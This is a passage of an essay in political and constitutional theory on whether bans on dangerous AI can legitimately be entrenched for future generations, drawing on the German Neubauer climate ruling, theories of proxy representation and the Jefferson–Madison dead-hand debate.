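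### The German climate decision

Germany's constitutional court has already used reasoning of this kind against a legislature. The country's Climate Change Act of 2019 required greenhouse gas emissions to fall 55 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030 and set yearly limits until then. For later years, it told the government only to set further limits in 2025. Four groups of complainants, including children and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal, asked the court to find the Act inadequate. Lawyers usually call the case *Neubauer*, after one of the complainants, the climate activist Luisa Neubauer.

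In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the complainants on most points. It left the 2030 target in place and found that the state had not breached its duty to protect life and health. But it held that the Act violated the freedom of the complainants living in Germany because its rules for the years after 2030 were inadequate, and it gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to improve them.

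Carbon dioxide is almost impossible to remove from the atmosphere on a large scale, so the world can emit only a fixed further amount if warming is to stay below a given limit. An official advisory council put Germany's share at 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards. The Act allowed emissions that would use up most of this by 2030, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). Article 20a of the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and the judges read it as eventually requiring climate neutrality. So the more Germany emitted before 2030, the harsher the restrictions the constitution would later require. Because almost everything people do causes emissions, those restrictions could limit almost every kind of freedom.

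The judges described basic rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom", meaning that they protect people's freedom over time, including from burdens that today's laws push into the future. Parliament may not let people today use up so much of the carbon budget, while making so little effort themselves, that people later face drastic limits on how they live. Krämer-Hoppe (2021), in *The Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany*, calls this a new dimension of human rights in the court's case law.

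The freedom in question belonged to living people. The complainants in *Neubauer* won by asserting their own rights, as people who could expect to be alive after 2030, and not as representatives of future people. The judges said that the unborn have no basic rights yet, either as individuals or as whole generations. The state does have a duty to protect future generations, but it is "objective", meaning that it binds the state without giving anyone a matching right that they could enforce.

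What the judges said about Article 20a is more useful to supporters of entrenchment. They explained that the article constrains democratic decisions partly because election cycles make politics short-term and partly because future generations have no voice in politics. Supporters of an entrenched AI rule make much the same argument. But the judges were enforcing a duty concerning nature that was already entrenched in the constitution, and they didn't claim a power to create new duties for the sake of future generations.

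Some of the reasoning could carry over to AI. The state's duty to protect life covers future risks as well as present harms. The judges said that a law can conflict with the constitution before any harm occurs, especially if it starts a course of events that nobody can later correct. They relied partly on a 1978 decision about a fast-breeder nuclear reactor, which is a closer parallel to advanced AI than car exhausts are. The freedom argument also has a parallel. If a government lets companies build dangerous systems freely now, a later government might have to contain them with drastic surveillance of everyone who uses powerful computers. Young people could complain today about that threat to their freedom.

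Other parts of the ruling apply less well to AI. The judges had a temperature target that parliament itself had adopted, and a roughly linear relationship between total emissions and warming. AI risk has no agreed target and no equivalent of a carbon budget to divide between generations. Even with a target and a carbon budget, the judges thought the uncertainty too great to strike down the 2030 limits. They also gave parliament wide discretion over how to protect life, so a parliament that had passed any serious AI safety law would probably satisfy them.

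National action also achieves less against dangerous AI than against climate change. The judges said Germany couldn't excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions, although it produced only about 2 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. Every tonne it avoids helps a little. A German ban on dangerous AI might achieve nothing if someone in another country built an uncontrollable system, unless the ban helped bring about an international agreement.

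The precedent has limits even on climate. In 2022 the court declined to hear eleven complaints about climate legislation in the German states (*Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding the regulation of greenhouse gas reduction pathways*, 2022). In December 2025 the federal government was defending an amended version of the Climate Change Act before the same court, according to Table.Media's *Climate lawsuits* (2025).

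The 2021 decision also suggests a form of entrenchment that depends on evidence. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning, parliament may change the climate goal, but only openly, through legislation. If it weakens the goal, it must justify the change under Article 20a, unless reliable new research shows that warming is less harmful than feared. An AI ban could similarly let an ordinary majority lift it, but only after satisfying a court that there was good evidence that people could control the banned systems. That would suit trusteeship better than a rule that only counts votes, although judges would have to assess AI safety research and might do it badly.

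### Which AI rules the argument can entrench

If trusteeship justifies entrenching only some AI rules, the test for choosing them is whether later citizens could restore a rule if repealing it turned out to be a mistake. The examples below apply this test to four sample rules.

**A ban on systems that could escape human control** is the clearest case for entrenchment, because people might never be able to undo a mistaken repeal. But the argument covers only systems that could plausibly take control permanently, so it supports a narrow definition like ControlAI's, based on the ability to subvert the state, better than one that covers any system smarter than people.

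Suppose developers need a licence before they train a large model. Most of the scheme, including the fees, the forms and the choice of regulator, is ordinary regulation that a later parliament could restore if it were repealed. One exception may be a rule forbidding anyone to run the most dangerous kind of system without prior approval. That rule is a ban with a way to get permission, so trusteeship can justify entrenching it on the same grounds as a ban. The power to grant permission also needs limits, because an official who decides who may own the most powerful AI could help a small group take over permanently.

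If a new majority repealed a law requiring AI companies to pay authors whose books they use for training, some authors would lose income, and a few might give up writing for good. Those losses might be irreversible for them, but the public could still restore the law and compensate them, so trusteeship gives no reason to entrench it.

A rule requiring bias audits of hiring systems also fails the test. An employer that uses a discriminatory system may do serious injustice to thousands of people, but a later parliament can still require audits again and give the victims a remedy. The answer is less clear if the system decides who stays on the electoral register, since its errors might remove the voters who would elect a government to correct them. Even so, an unfair election is usually reversible. A constitution may still have good reasons to protect equal treatment in hiring, but those reasons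 are about equality and apply whether or not the harm is reversible.

The trusteeship argument can therefore justify entrenching only a small part of AI law, not a whole regulatory code for the sake of future generations. This limit makes the argument harder to abuse. Almost any policy has some effect on democracy, so a looser test would let today's majority entrench whatever it favoured.

### The options that a ban closes

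The most serious difficulty is that delay also closes options, most obviously for patients who die before advanced AI can find a cure. Defenders of trusteeship have a partial reply, that a public that has lost many of its members can still vote to lift the ban. But this shows only that trusteeship is about the loss of self-government. It doesn't show that the loss of lives matters less, and a government deciding whether to keep a ban would have to weigh both.

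Protection from other dangers is a harder case because it concerns self-government, which the trustee is supposed to preserve. An engineered pandemic might end self-government as permanently as AI would. If advanced AI could prevent such a pandemic, banning it would also put what the trustee holds at risk.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a powerful AI today carries a 5 per cent chance of irreversible catastrophe, but that if all goes well the AI removes every other danger of this kind. Without it, those other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Suppose also that ten more years of safety research would cut the risk from AI to 4 per cent. Waiting would then reduce the risk from AI by one percentage point and add about one percentage point from the other dangers, so the two choices are almost equal. Waiting is better if the research makes faster progress,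 but only adds risk if the research makes none.

On the same numbers, a permanent ban looks much worse than a temporary one. After about fifty years, the accumulated risk from other dangers would pass the 5 per cent that the ban was meant to avoid. That assumes nobody finds another way to reduce those dangers, which is probably too pessimistic. Better vaccines and disease surveillance would help against pandemics, and researchers might develop them with AI that could not escape control. People would lose less under a narrow ban if they could get more of these benefits from safer systems.

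Nobody knows the real numbers, and the answer may change as research develops. A trustee therefore has reason to review the ban regularly and to leave later citizens a lawful way to lift it. A demanding repeal procedure, perhaps requiring published evidence and a second vote after an election, would suit this purpose better than a clause that nobody can amend. Some danger would remain, because even a settled and well-informed majority can be wrong about whether a system is safe.

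## The objection that appointed proxies have no democratic mandate

Both arguments so far have somebody act for future people, either as their representative or as the trustee of their self-government. Critics object that nobody has a mandate to do this. For example, a constitution might bar any legislature from lifting an AI ban without the consent of a commissioner for future generations. Suppose a newly elected majority votes to lift the ban in 2040, and the commissioner refuses. Unlike the members of that majority, she was not elected. Politicians appointed her, and she claims to speak for future people rather than for those politicians.

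### Nobody to appoint the proxy or dismiss her

When Congress passes a law, we say that the American people have acted through Congress. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey distinguish representatives from guardians and advocates on this basis, since we attribute a representative's acts to her constituents, whereas a guardian's acts remain the guardian's own. Traditionally, we may attribute a representative's acts to her constituents only if she has some kind of mandate from them and her acts roughly match their interests. People not yet born can neither appoint nor dismiss a commissioner who represents them, so when she blocks the repeal of an AI safety rule, it is hard to maintain that the people of 2090 have blocked it.

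Living constituents can also contradict their representatives between elections. If an MP announces that farmers want a tariff, farmers who don't want one can tell the newspapers. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, calls this discursive accountability. She admits that it often works badly for marginalised groups, but future generations can't take part in it at all.

We already let people act for others who never chose them. Courts appoint guardians for infants, and doctors consult relatives when a patient is unconscious. But a guardian mostly manages the infant's own affairs, a court can supervise her, and the child may object once grown. A commissioner with a veto can overrule millions of adults who voted the other way. The lack of a mandate therefore matters little when a proxy only gives advice, but more as her power over other people grows.

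If we knew future people's interests well, we could check the commissioner's decisions against them, which might partly make up for her missing mandate. We can safely guess, for example, that hardly anyone in 2090 will want to live under a permanent dictatorship. But she can't judge from such guesses whether a particular kind of AI system is dangerous, which is what most disputes over repeal will be about.

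### A proxy whom no constituent can contradict

According to the Blog of the APA's *Democracy and Future Generations*, the philosopher Anja Karnein worries that proxies may find speaking for future people a convenient way to further their own agendas, because they are not directly accountable and future interests are so uncertain and varied. Setälä notes that people have invoked posterity for goals that everyone could accept, such as a liveable environment, but also for disputable ones, such as preserving particular cultural values, and for immoral ones, such as rebuilding an empire. She suspects that dictators make the worst of these claims, because elected politicians at least have to face living voters and critics.

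AI policy gives plenty of scope for such agendas. A company that wants to release a powerful model can argue that future patients need the medicines it will help discover. If the same company fears cheaper rivals, it can argue that future people need a licensing system, and propose one that is too expensive for small competitors. An AI safety researcher who becomes commissioner may sincerely believe that future people need more AI safety research by people with her training. A campaigner who has spent ten years demanding a ban will find it hard to conclude that future people would be better off without one, and his donors may be even more reluctant to accept that conclusion.

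These people may all be sincere, and any of them may be right. But if they are wrong, the people they speak for can't correct them. If a trade union leader misrepresented what his members wanted, they would soon object.

Living opponents can supply some of the missing criticism, as when rival experts dispute the researcher's claims or campaigners dispute the company's. Setälä thinks that such scrutiny, together with elections, may eliminate the most distorted claims. Scrutiny works less well when the critics know much less than the speaker, as outsiders usually do about a company's unreleased systems. The critics also have agendas, and no future person can contradict them either.

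Karnein's worry is a stronger objection to an office than to a rule. A commissioner with wide discretion can pursue an agenda case by case for years. The text of an entrenched rule is public before the vote, and its drafters lose control of it afterwards unless they also staff the body that sets the technical thresholds. With a rule, the main danger is in the drafting. A company that got a favourable definition of "superintelligence" into a constitution might benefit for decades, because a majority that noticed the problem couldn't simply vote to correct it.

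### Beckman's argument from constitutional power

Karnein's worry would not apply to a perfectly honest and well-informed commissioner, but an argument Ludvig Beckman made in 2023 would. Beckman grants that proxies may advance future people's interests and, for the sake of argument, that democratic principles of inclusion cover people not yet born. He still concludes that democratic legitimacy can't require anyone to represent them.

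In Beckman's account, a democratic political body must include everyone, and its members must also hold constitutional power, the power to make and change the rules that fix what the body may decide. He takes this idea from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who called it control of the agenda. Beckman imagines an association in which every member can vote, but only on three subjects, under a rule the members don't control. However fair the votes are, the members don't fully govern themselves, because whoever controls the rule decides what they may vote on. Elections under colonial rule or military tutelage have the same defect.

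Whether a proxy makes a government more legitimate depends on how inclusion and constitutional power combine. Suppose we score each from 0 to 1. If we add the scores, raising inclusion from 0 to 1 always adds a point, so a proxy makes a government more legitimate even if future people have no constitutional power. If we multiply them, a zero for constitutional power makes the product zero however high inclusion is. Beckman compares the second case to a dinner at which good wine improves the meal only if the food is decent.

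Beckman argues for multiplication from two of Dahl's other criteria, a real opportunity to participate and an informed understanding of the choices. A country is not even half-democratic if its citizens understand politics perfectly but have no way to take part in it, or if they vote with no idea what they are voting on. He thinks people without constitutional power are in a similar position, because they can't protect themselves by taking an issue out of the government's control or bring an excluded issue back under their own.

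The last step is that future people can't hold constitutional power. Theorists disagree about what it means for any people to hold it, so Beckman considers two accounts. On one, it is "constituent power", the ability to make or overturn a constitution without legal limit. Only living people can start a revolution. Proxies for future people could sit in a constituent assembly, but a proxy's office has only the powers the law gives it, so no proxy can exercise unlimited power on anyone's behalf.

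On the other account, constitutional power is itself a legal power, such as the right to vote on amendments, and a legislature could give proxies that right. Beckman replies that all legal powers rest in the end on what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the rule of recognition, the shared practice by which judges and other senior officials identify valid law. No legislature enacts that practice, and only the living take part in it, so the living keep ultimate control over the constitution however many votes proxies have.

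If all these steps hold, future people always have zero constitutional power, so representing them adds nothing to democratic legitimacy. Beckman says the long-term effects of our policies can still raise moral concerns, though not democratic ones. Someone who thinks we owe future people an AI ban as a matter of justice can therefore accept his whole argument.

### Whether the two requirements really multiply

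Colonial history offers a test of the multiplication premise. In 1931 Britain extended the vote in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, from a small minority of men to most adults of both sexes, but kept the power to change the island's constitution. If inclusion counts for nothing without constitutional power, giving the vote to women and the poor did not make Ceylon's government any more democratically legitimate. That is difficult to believe, because a colony whose assembly is elected by most adults, though still well short of democracy, seems closer to it than one whose assembly is elected by landowners.

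Beckman could answer that the new voters gained some informal influence over the constitution, which they could use to press for independence. Their score for constitutional power would then be low rather than zero, and wider inclusion would raise the product. This answer is reasonable, but it makes his argument depend on the score being exactly zero. His own examples also depend on a score of zero. Voters who know nothing about their choices may not be taking part in a democracy, but real voters who know a little certainly are. If a proxy's vote on constitutional amendments could give future people even a little constitutional power, multiplying the scores would no longer show that including them is pointless.

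Beckman therefore needs the claim that they can have no constitutional power at all, and his appeal to the rule of recognition, the practice by which senior officials identify valid law, supports it only weakly. Most living citizens take no part in that practice. If that deprived them of constitutional power, practically no citizen of any democracy would have any. Beckman acknowledges this difficulty, saying that it isn't clear what follows from this step and that a vote on the constitution might be enough for constitutional power, whoever controls the rule of recognition.

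Under the lower standard, a legislature could give proxies the same constitutional votes as anyone else. Future people would still differ from living citizens because they neither choose nor instruct the people who cast those votes. That is the original objection about authorisation and accountability, so Beckman's more elaborate argument seems incomplete without the simpler one.

His emphasis on constitutional power also supports the trusteeship argument. Anyone who thinks this power is indispensable to democracy has a strong reason to ensure that later people inherit it, and that reason applies even if nobody represents them.

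Beckman does not object to entrenched rules as such, either. He thinks a constitutional limit on a government's power to promote fossil fuels, for example, is legitimate if citizens control the limit, directly or indirectly. A constitutional AI ban could pass the same test if citizens had a real opportunity to amend it, but would fail if nobody could ever amend it.

### Recognition by parliaments and courts

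Many defenders of proxies accept that future people can't give anyone a mandate and look for a different basis for representation. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argues that a person becomes a representative when the relevant audience accepts her as one, whether or not the people she represents have authorised her. For example, other states treat whoever controls a country's army as its representative, even if no citizen voted for him.

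Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, uses this account to identify real proxies. He counts only bodies that a parliament or government recognises and gives regular access to its decisions, and he found 25 in liberal democracies. In Israel, candidates for commissioner needed a relevant degree and five years' work in the field, and had to have stayed out of politics for two years. A public committee nominated at least two candidates, and the speaker of parliament appointed one with the agreement of a parliamentary committee.

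Courts can also be an audience for claims to represent future generations. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey recount that in 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children to sue over logging licences on behalf of themselves, their generation and later ones.

In these cases the mandate comes from the parliament or court that recognises the proxy. That is enough for her to address a committee or bring a lawsuit, but it gives her a poor claim to overrule the parliament, since the parliament's recognition makes her a representative. A parliament could bind itself to respect her veto, but we would then need a reason why the next parliament must respect it too.

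Recognition can also go to the wrong person. Rehfeld lets the audience use any rule to recognise a representative, so a ministry could recognise an AI company's chief scientist as the representative of future people. Karnein thinks the rule must satisfy some background norms about how representatives relate to the people they represent. A Dutch court came closer to Karnein's view in 2015, when it let the environmental foundation Urgenda sue, partly because the foundation's statutes committed it to a more sustainable society. For AI, a court would have to decide whether an organisation's stated aims match the interests of future people, which is what the organisation and its opponents disagree about.

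### Young people and others who share the interests

A gay legislator may speak for gay people throughout the country, although only one district elected her. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls this surrogate representation. It depends on shared characteristics or policy commitments rather than an electoral tie. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey consider extending it across time, with young people as the obvious surrogates for future generations. Parliaments could hold more young people, since the average parliamentarian is 53 and half the world's population is under 26. One proposal would reserve a tenth of the seats for people under 30.

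A young MP has a mandate only from the voters who elected her. How well she can represent people not yet born depends on how closely her interests match theirs, and the match gets worse the further in the future they live. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey note that young people may prefer measures that help them adapt to climate change soon over measures that prevent damage much later. Research on whether the old discount the future more than the young do has produced mixed results.

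The interests of young people today and future generations could diverge, as in the earlier example of an AI system that produces a medicine in 2060 but mostly endangers people born after 2100. Someone who is 20 in 2026 will be 54 when the medicine arrives and 94 in 2100. She has good reason to want the system, so she would be an unreliable spokesperson for the people who would bear most of the risk. She would be a much better spokesperson if the danger were likely to come within her lifetime, but then she could argue for her own interests.

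Santos Campos, who later devised the backward-looking test, makes a similar distinction (Campos 2020). He holds that future persons cannot be politically represented, but that politicians can take their interests into account by representing children, whom he treats as "semi-future members" of the represented. Children, unlike the unborn, can eventually hold their spokesperson to account.

Surrogates could also be chosen for a shared commitment rather than their age. The political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future people, with only members of environmental organisations allowed to vote for them or stand. In an AI version, members of AI safety organisations would fill the seats. These MPs would have a mandate from the organisations' members, who would have more voting power than other citizens. According to Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, few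 scholars now think Dobson's scheme is desirable or realistic. An AI version would also invite the abuse that Karnein fears.

### Whom future people would accept

When a doctor asks a relative to consent for an unconscious patient, the relative is supposed to work out what the patient would have chosen, not what the relative would prefer. Byskov and Hyams base a test for proxies on this analogy in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* A legitimate representative must be willing and able to represent future people's interests in a way we can reasonably expect those people would approve of if they could.

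Almost any candidate could claim to pass this test, so Byskov and Hyams derive two more concrete requirements for climate policy. First, the representative must have lived with the harmful effects of climate change or similar hazards, because expert advisers can supply scientific knowledge but not the experience of losing a home to a flood. Second, the representative must be motivated to represent future people fairly. Since candidates can fake motivation, Byskov and Hyams cite psychological research suggesting that people empathize with those who have similar experiences, and that this empathy makes them willing to help. They conclude that the best representatives come from communities that climate change has already harmed.

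The requirement of experience is hard to apply to AI because nobody has lived through human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who have lost a job or a welfare payment because of a faulty algorithm know something important about AI, but those harms are reversible. The nearest equivalent for permanent rule by a few may be people who have lived under a dictatorship that seemed permanent. They could speak with authority about losing self-government, but they would have no special insight into whether a given AI system might cause it.

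The test supplies only a hypothetical mandate, which is much weaker than a real one. Byskov and Hyams quote the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's complaint that if a proposal is fair, claiming that people would have agreed to it adds nothing. They don't take sides, and are content if the test amounts to requiring the representative to consider future people's interests fairly. A representative who did so would be a conscientious official, but future people would still not have authorised her.

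Byskov and Hyams also separate the choice of a representative from the choice of a policy. Future people need only find the representative acceptable, and the institutions should then require her to reach a compromise with the representatives of people alive today. On this view, a proxy who passed the test would be entitled to take part in negotiations over an AI ban. She would have no right to impose the result, and the test does not make the result hard to repeal.

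### Experts who act as future people would

Juries represent the public without taking instructions from it. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such representatives indicative because their actions indicate what the people they represent would do in their place. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey think that independent offices for future generations fit this description fairly well. The office needs a narrow, clear brief and close public scrutiny. It should also be independent of elected politicians and have members with both expertise and suitable motives.

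An expert commission that only judged whether a proposed AI system could escape human control might meet these conditions better than one with a general brief to protect future generations. It would still face questions that technical expertise doesn't answer, such as how much risk people should accept in return for a cure for cancer, or whether the interests of people born in 2050 should count for as much as those of people born in 2250. Engineers have no better claim than anybody else to answer these on behalf of the unborn. Pettit also assumes that the people represented broadly accept the standards by which the experts decide, and future people can't tell us whether they do.

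The commission's actual mandate comes from the politicians who write its brief, appoint its members and can abolish it. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey call this "derivative legitimacy" and warn that putting such an office in the constitution may undermine that legitimacy. Rose takes nearly the opposite view. He ranks proxies by the strength of their legal basis, with constitutional entrenchment at the top, and says that a stronger basis brings more political legitimacy and more security.

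The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the same step can increase authorisation and reduce accountability. If two-thirds of a parliament write an AI commission into the constitution, representatives of more people have authorised it than if a bare majority had created it by statute. But an ordinary majority can then no longer abolish it for doing a bad job.

### Citizens' panels

Many scholars, including the political scientist Graham Smith, now favour panels of ordinary citizens chosen by lot as a remedy. According to Setälä, Smith sees advantages in these panels over existing representative institutions and wants officials for future generations to work with them. Panel members don't seek re-election, so they have less reason to favour quick results. They hear from experts and have to give one another reasons, which may expose a self-serving claim about future generations before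 it influences a decision.

Researchers have also tried to represent future people through a method called future design. Participants imagine that they have travelled forward in time without ageing, and then argue for the interests of the people living then. In one exercise, half the participants represented future generations and wore special clothing to mark the role. The researchers found that this could change people's priorities and expose conflicts between the generations.

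Setälä cautions that a panel that can correct misinformed claims about future people's interests may still neglect those interests when they are expensive to protect. If most members would lose from a policy, they may give little weight to claims on behalf of the unborn, and discussion can reinforce a bias they all share. Someone in costume may effectively remind a panel of the people of 2090, but those people haven't chosen her and can't correct how she represents them.

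A panel can claim a mandate because it resembles the living public and because a parliament sets it up. The claim has some force. Setälä cites studies in which people trusted such panels more than elected politicians, and others in which panels made unwelcome decisions easier to accept. She also argues that panels are a more democratic constraint on politicians than courts or expert bodies, because they involve more citizens in policy. But the public never voted for the members and can't remove them, so a panel with a permanent veto over repeal of an AI ban would need some further authority.

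### AI systems as proxies

In *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, Konstantin Scheuermann and Angela Aristidou (2024) suggest that AI systems could stand in for people who can't attend. They distinguish a right to voice from a right to decide. A system with only a right to voice would give analysis and recommendations to the humans who make the decision, while a system with both rights would join the discussion and vote. They think the voting roles show promise but raise complex ethical and legal questions. They would let affected people and subject experts decide which rights a system should have, and they want its training data disclosed.

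A system of this kind has only the authority its human sponsors give it. It would have to extrapolate the wishes of people in 2090 from the writings of people who lived before 2040, as a human proxy would. Its fluency might even make matters worse by leading listeners to mistake a guess for the actual views of future people. If the question is whether to ban more powerful AI, the firm that supplies the system may also have a large financial interest in the answer. Karnein's worry would then apply to the supplier, whose influence on the system's recommendations could be very hard to detect.

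### Less power, and so less need of a mandate

Beckman himself has defended an ombudsman for future generations, an independent official who can investigate and criticise but can't punish anyone or compel anyone to act (Beckman and Uggla 2017, *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*). He and Uggla think that lacking these powers makes the office easier for parliaments to accept and more compatible with various ideas of democratic legitimacy. They point to ombudsmen in other fields who have made a political difference without such powers.

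This defence doesn't extend to entrenched rules. If an ombudsman reports that lifting an AI ban would be reckless, the majority can still lift it. Because she can't stop the majority from acting, she needs hardly any mandate to publish her opinion, just as a newspaper needs none. An entrenched ban does stop the majority from acting, so anyone who wants the ban to bind has to defend it on other grounds.

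Rose describes some proxies with intermediate powers. The government must answer some proxies' recommendations in writing, giving reasons if it departs from them, while other proxies can suspend a decision for a time. A duty to give reasons leaves the government free to decide. A power to suspend decisions compels the government to some extent, but still lets the majority get its way in the end, as does Ekeli's delay until the next election.

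Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, would give offices for future generations the right to propose laws but not to delay or prevent them. He says this secures the offices' democratic legitimacy. He argues that if everyone born in the next hundred years could vote on energy policy at the next election, every party would rush to rewrite its programme. His office would put some of the resulting proposals before parliament. Any law that passed would have parliament's mandate, so the office wouldn't need one from future people.

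Under Tremmel's design, an office that can propose laws could force a vote on banning superintelligence even when no party wanted to raise the subject, which Ekeli's power of delay can't do. But unlike a power of delay, it couldn't hold up the repeal of a ban. It could propose restoring the ban the following week, which would be enough for most policies, but by then a company might have released a system that nobody could control.

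### A mandate from a referendum

Voters can directly give an entrenched rule a mandate. If they approve an AI ban in a referendum, nobody has to claim authority from people who don't exist yet, and the rule limits later legislatures with the electorate's consent. If repeal also requires a simple majority in a referendum, later voters keep the final decision. Such a rule would meet Beckman's condition that citizens control the limits on their own government. A commissioner or an expert board would also find it harder to use the rule for a private agenda, although campaigners and companies could still spend heavily on the vote.

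But this mandate comes from the people who vote, and it would be just as good if they all thought only of themselves. Some might support the ban for the sake of their great-grandchildren, and others because they fear for their own lives. Future people's interests could persuade voters without adding to the authority of the result.

That authority also weakens over time. The youngest people to vote in a referendum in 2030 would be 78 in 2090, and most of the adults then living under the ban would never have had a say in it. They could overturn it with a vote of their own if repeal needed only a simple majority, but if it needed two-thirds, the ban would stand even if 60 per cent of them wanted to lift it.

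## The objection that entrenchment binds the people it is meant to protect

In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson calculated that 19 years is the longest a law can rightfully bind people who had no part in making it. By that standard, an AI ban that voters approved in 2030 would lapse in 2049, and a government that enforced it after that would be acting by force and not by right. Constitutional theorists now call this the dead-hand objection, because an entrenched rule lets earlier people govern later ones who never agreed to it. The objection is especially awkward for people who want to entrench AI rules for the sake of future generations, because the rules would bind those same generations.

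### Jefferson's calculation

Jefferson thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but don't own it outright. He was thinking mainly of public debt. He imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed from Genoese moneylenders to "eat, drink, and be merry", with no interest due for 19 years. He saw no reason why the French of 1789 should repay such a loan.

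To find the limit, he first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, but at 54 for only one, because a longer loan would have to be repaid by people who never took it out. Real generations overlap, so he then calculated when most of the adults who made a decision would be dead. He used a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which recorded the ages at death of 23,994 people, and imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and died at those ages. It would always have 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. With modern lifespans, the same method would give a term of roughly thirty years or more.

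Jefferson then applied the limit to constitutions and ordinary laws as well as debts. He expected the reply that later generations remain free because they can repeal any law they dislike, and he answered that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent". He argued that the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture legislatures, and bribery corrupts them. A majority may therefore fail to repeal a law it dislikes, whereas a law with an end date lapses unless somebody acts to keep it. The obstacles he described are accidental and affect even ordinary laws, and an entrenched rule adds a deliberate one.

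Jefferson's starting principle also helps defenders of entrenchment. One reason he gave against binding successors was that a man who could do it might "eat up the usufruct of the lands for several generations to come". A majority that gambled on an irreversible AI catastrophe would do the same on a far larger scale. The principle therefore rules out the gamble as well as the permanent ban. Jefferson didn't explain who may stop a living majority that is about to violate it.

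### Paine and Madison

In *The Rights of Man* (1791), Thomas Paine answered Edmund Burke, who had cited Parliament's promise, after the revolution of 1688, to submit itself and its "posterities" to William and Mary for ever. Paine called "governing beyond the grave" the most insolent of all tyrannies. But he accepted old laws as such, arguing that they stay in force because the living have not repealed them, and that this failure to repeal counts as consent. He objected to clauses that claim nobody can ever repeal them, because people can't consent to something they have no power to refuse.

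On Paine's view, an AI ban in an ordinary statute could legitimately last for centuries, while an unamendable ban would be void from the first day. A ban that needs a two-thirds vote to repeal falls somewhere in between. Paine accepted that some public acts, such as land sales and company charters, need to be permanent. In 1805 he proposed making such acts harder to adopt by requiring the approval of two successive legislatures, with an election in between. Most entrenchment instead makes a commitment harder to repeal.

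In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790, Madison replied that Jefferson's doctrine was a great idea but not "in all respects compatible with the course of human affairs". He argued that property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared expiry. He also thought that some burdens properly pass to later generations, because the benefits do too. If a country borrows to repel an invasion, its descendants are spared conquest and may fairly share the cost, provided that they don't pay more than the benefit they received. An AI ban that prevented a catastrophe would meet this test, but the people who want to lift it in 2090 will probably think that it prevented nothing.

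Madison's broader answer was tacit assent, meaning that we may assume the living accept an established law unless they explicitly dissent. Otherwise, everybody who came of age would have to approve every existing law, including the rule that the majority decides. This answer works well for most old laws, which few people think about, but not when a majority has voted to lift a ban and fallen short of two-thirds, because that majority has explicitly dissented.

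Madison's more helpful argument was that majority rule is itself only a convention, and a constitution may require "a greater proportion". So a simple majority has no natural right to win. But the people of 2090 would have inherited both the two-thirds requirement and the ban from the same dead voters. Jefferson and Madison never settled the matter. In 1816 Jefferson was still privately urging frequent revision of constitutions, in *Jefferson Letter to Kercheval*, and Madison still disagreed.

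### Ulysses and his grandson

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. The political theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard model of precommitment, a decision to restrict one's own later choices, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On this model, a people that adopts a constitution is protecting itself, while calm, against what it might do in a panic or a rage.

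Ulysses binds himself, but a generation that entrenches a rule for sixty years mostly binds others. Ulysses gives the order, hears the song and goes free once the ship has passed. An entrenched AI ban is more like Ulysses leaving instructions for his unborn grandson to be tied to the mast whenever the boy goes to sea. The instructions might be wise, but they aren't self-control, so Ulysses has to argue that he owes the boy this protection or that the boy would thank him for it. Elster came to accept much of this criticism. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he cited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others.

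The comparison fails gradually, because generations overlap. Most people who vote for a ban in 2030 will still be alive in 2040, so a ten-year entrenchment largely binds the people who chose it, but nearly all of them will be dead by 2090.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, thinks the comparison often fails even within one lifetime. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999) he contrasts two people who each give a friend a key. One is about to start drinking and hands over her car keys. The other has decided, after long doubt, to believe in God, so she locks up her theology books and gives the key away. If her doubts return and she asks for the key back, a friend who refuses is taking sides in an argument she is still having with herself, whereas the drinker's friend is protecting her from a lapse. Waldron thinks most constitutional disputes are like the second case, because citizens who disagree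 about rights don't have impaired judgment as the drinker does.

A majority might want to lift an AI ban because it is tempted by the prospect of beating a rival country or by the enormous profits investors are promising. It might also want to lift the ban because ten years of research have shown how to keep the banned systems under control. A two-thirds rule obstructs repeal equally in both cases, so the argument for precommitment depends on a forecast that temptation will be the more common reason for repeal.

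Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, defended binding later people on other grounds in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He compares constitutional rules to rules of grammar, which limit what we can say but also let us say much more than we could without them. A majority can't form unless earlier people have settled who votes and how votes are counted. The oldest surviving Greek law on stone, from Dreros in Crete, similarly bound later citizens so that power would keep changing hands. Santos Campos recounts that it barred a man who had served as *kosmos*, a high city office, from serving again for ten years.

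An AI ban is different, because a parliament can meet and vote without one. Holmes's defence covers such a ban only if the banned systems could end voting, so it applies only to the narrow class of AI rules that the trusteeship argument also supports. The philosopher Axel Gosseries, who has written on "generational sovereignty", the idea that each generation should govern itself, describes constitutions as double-edged because they can protect and restrict a later generation's power to rule itself at the same time.

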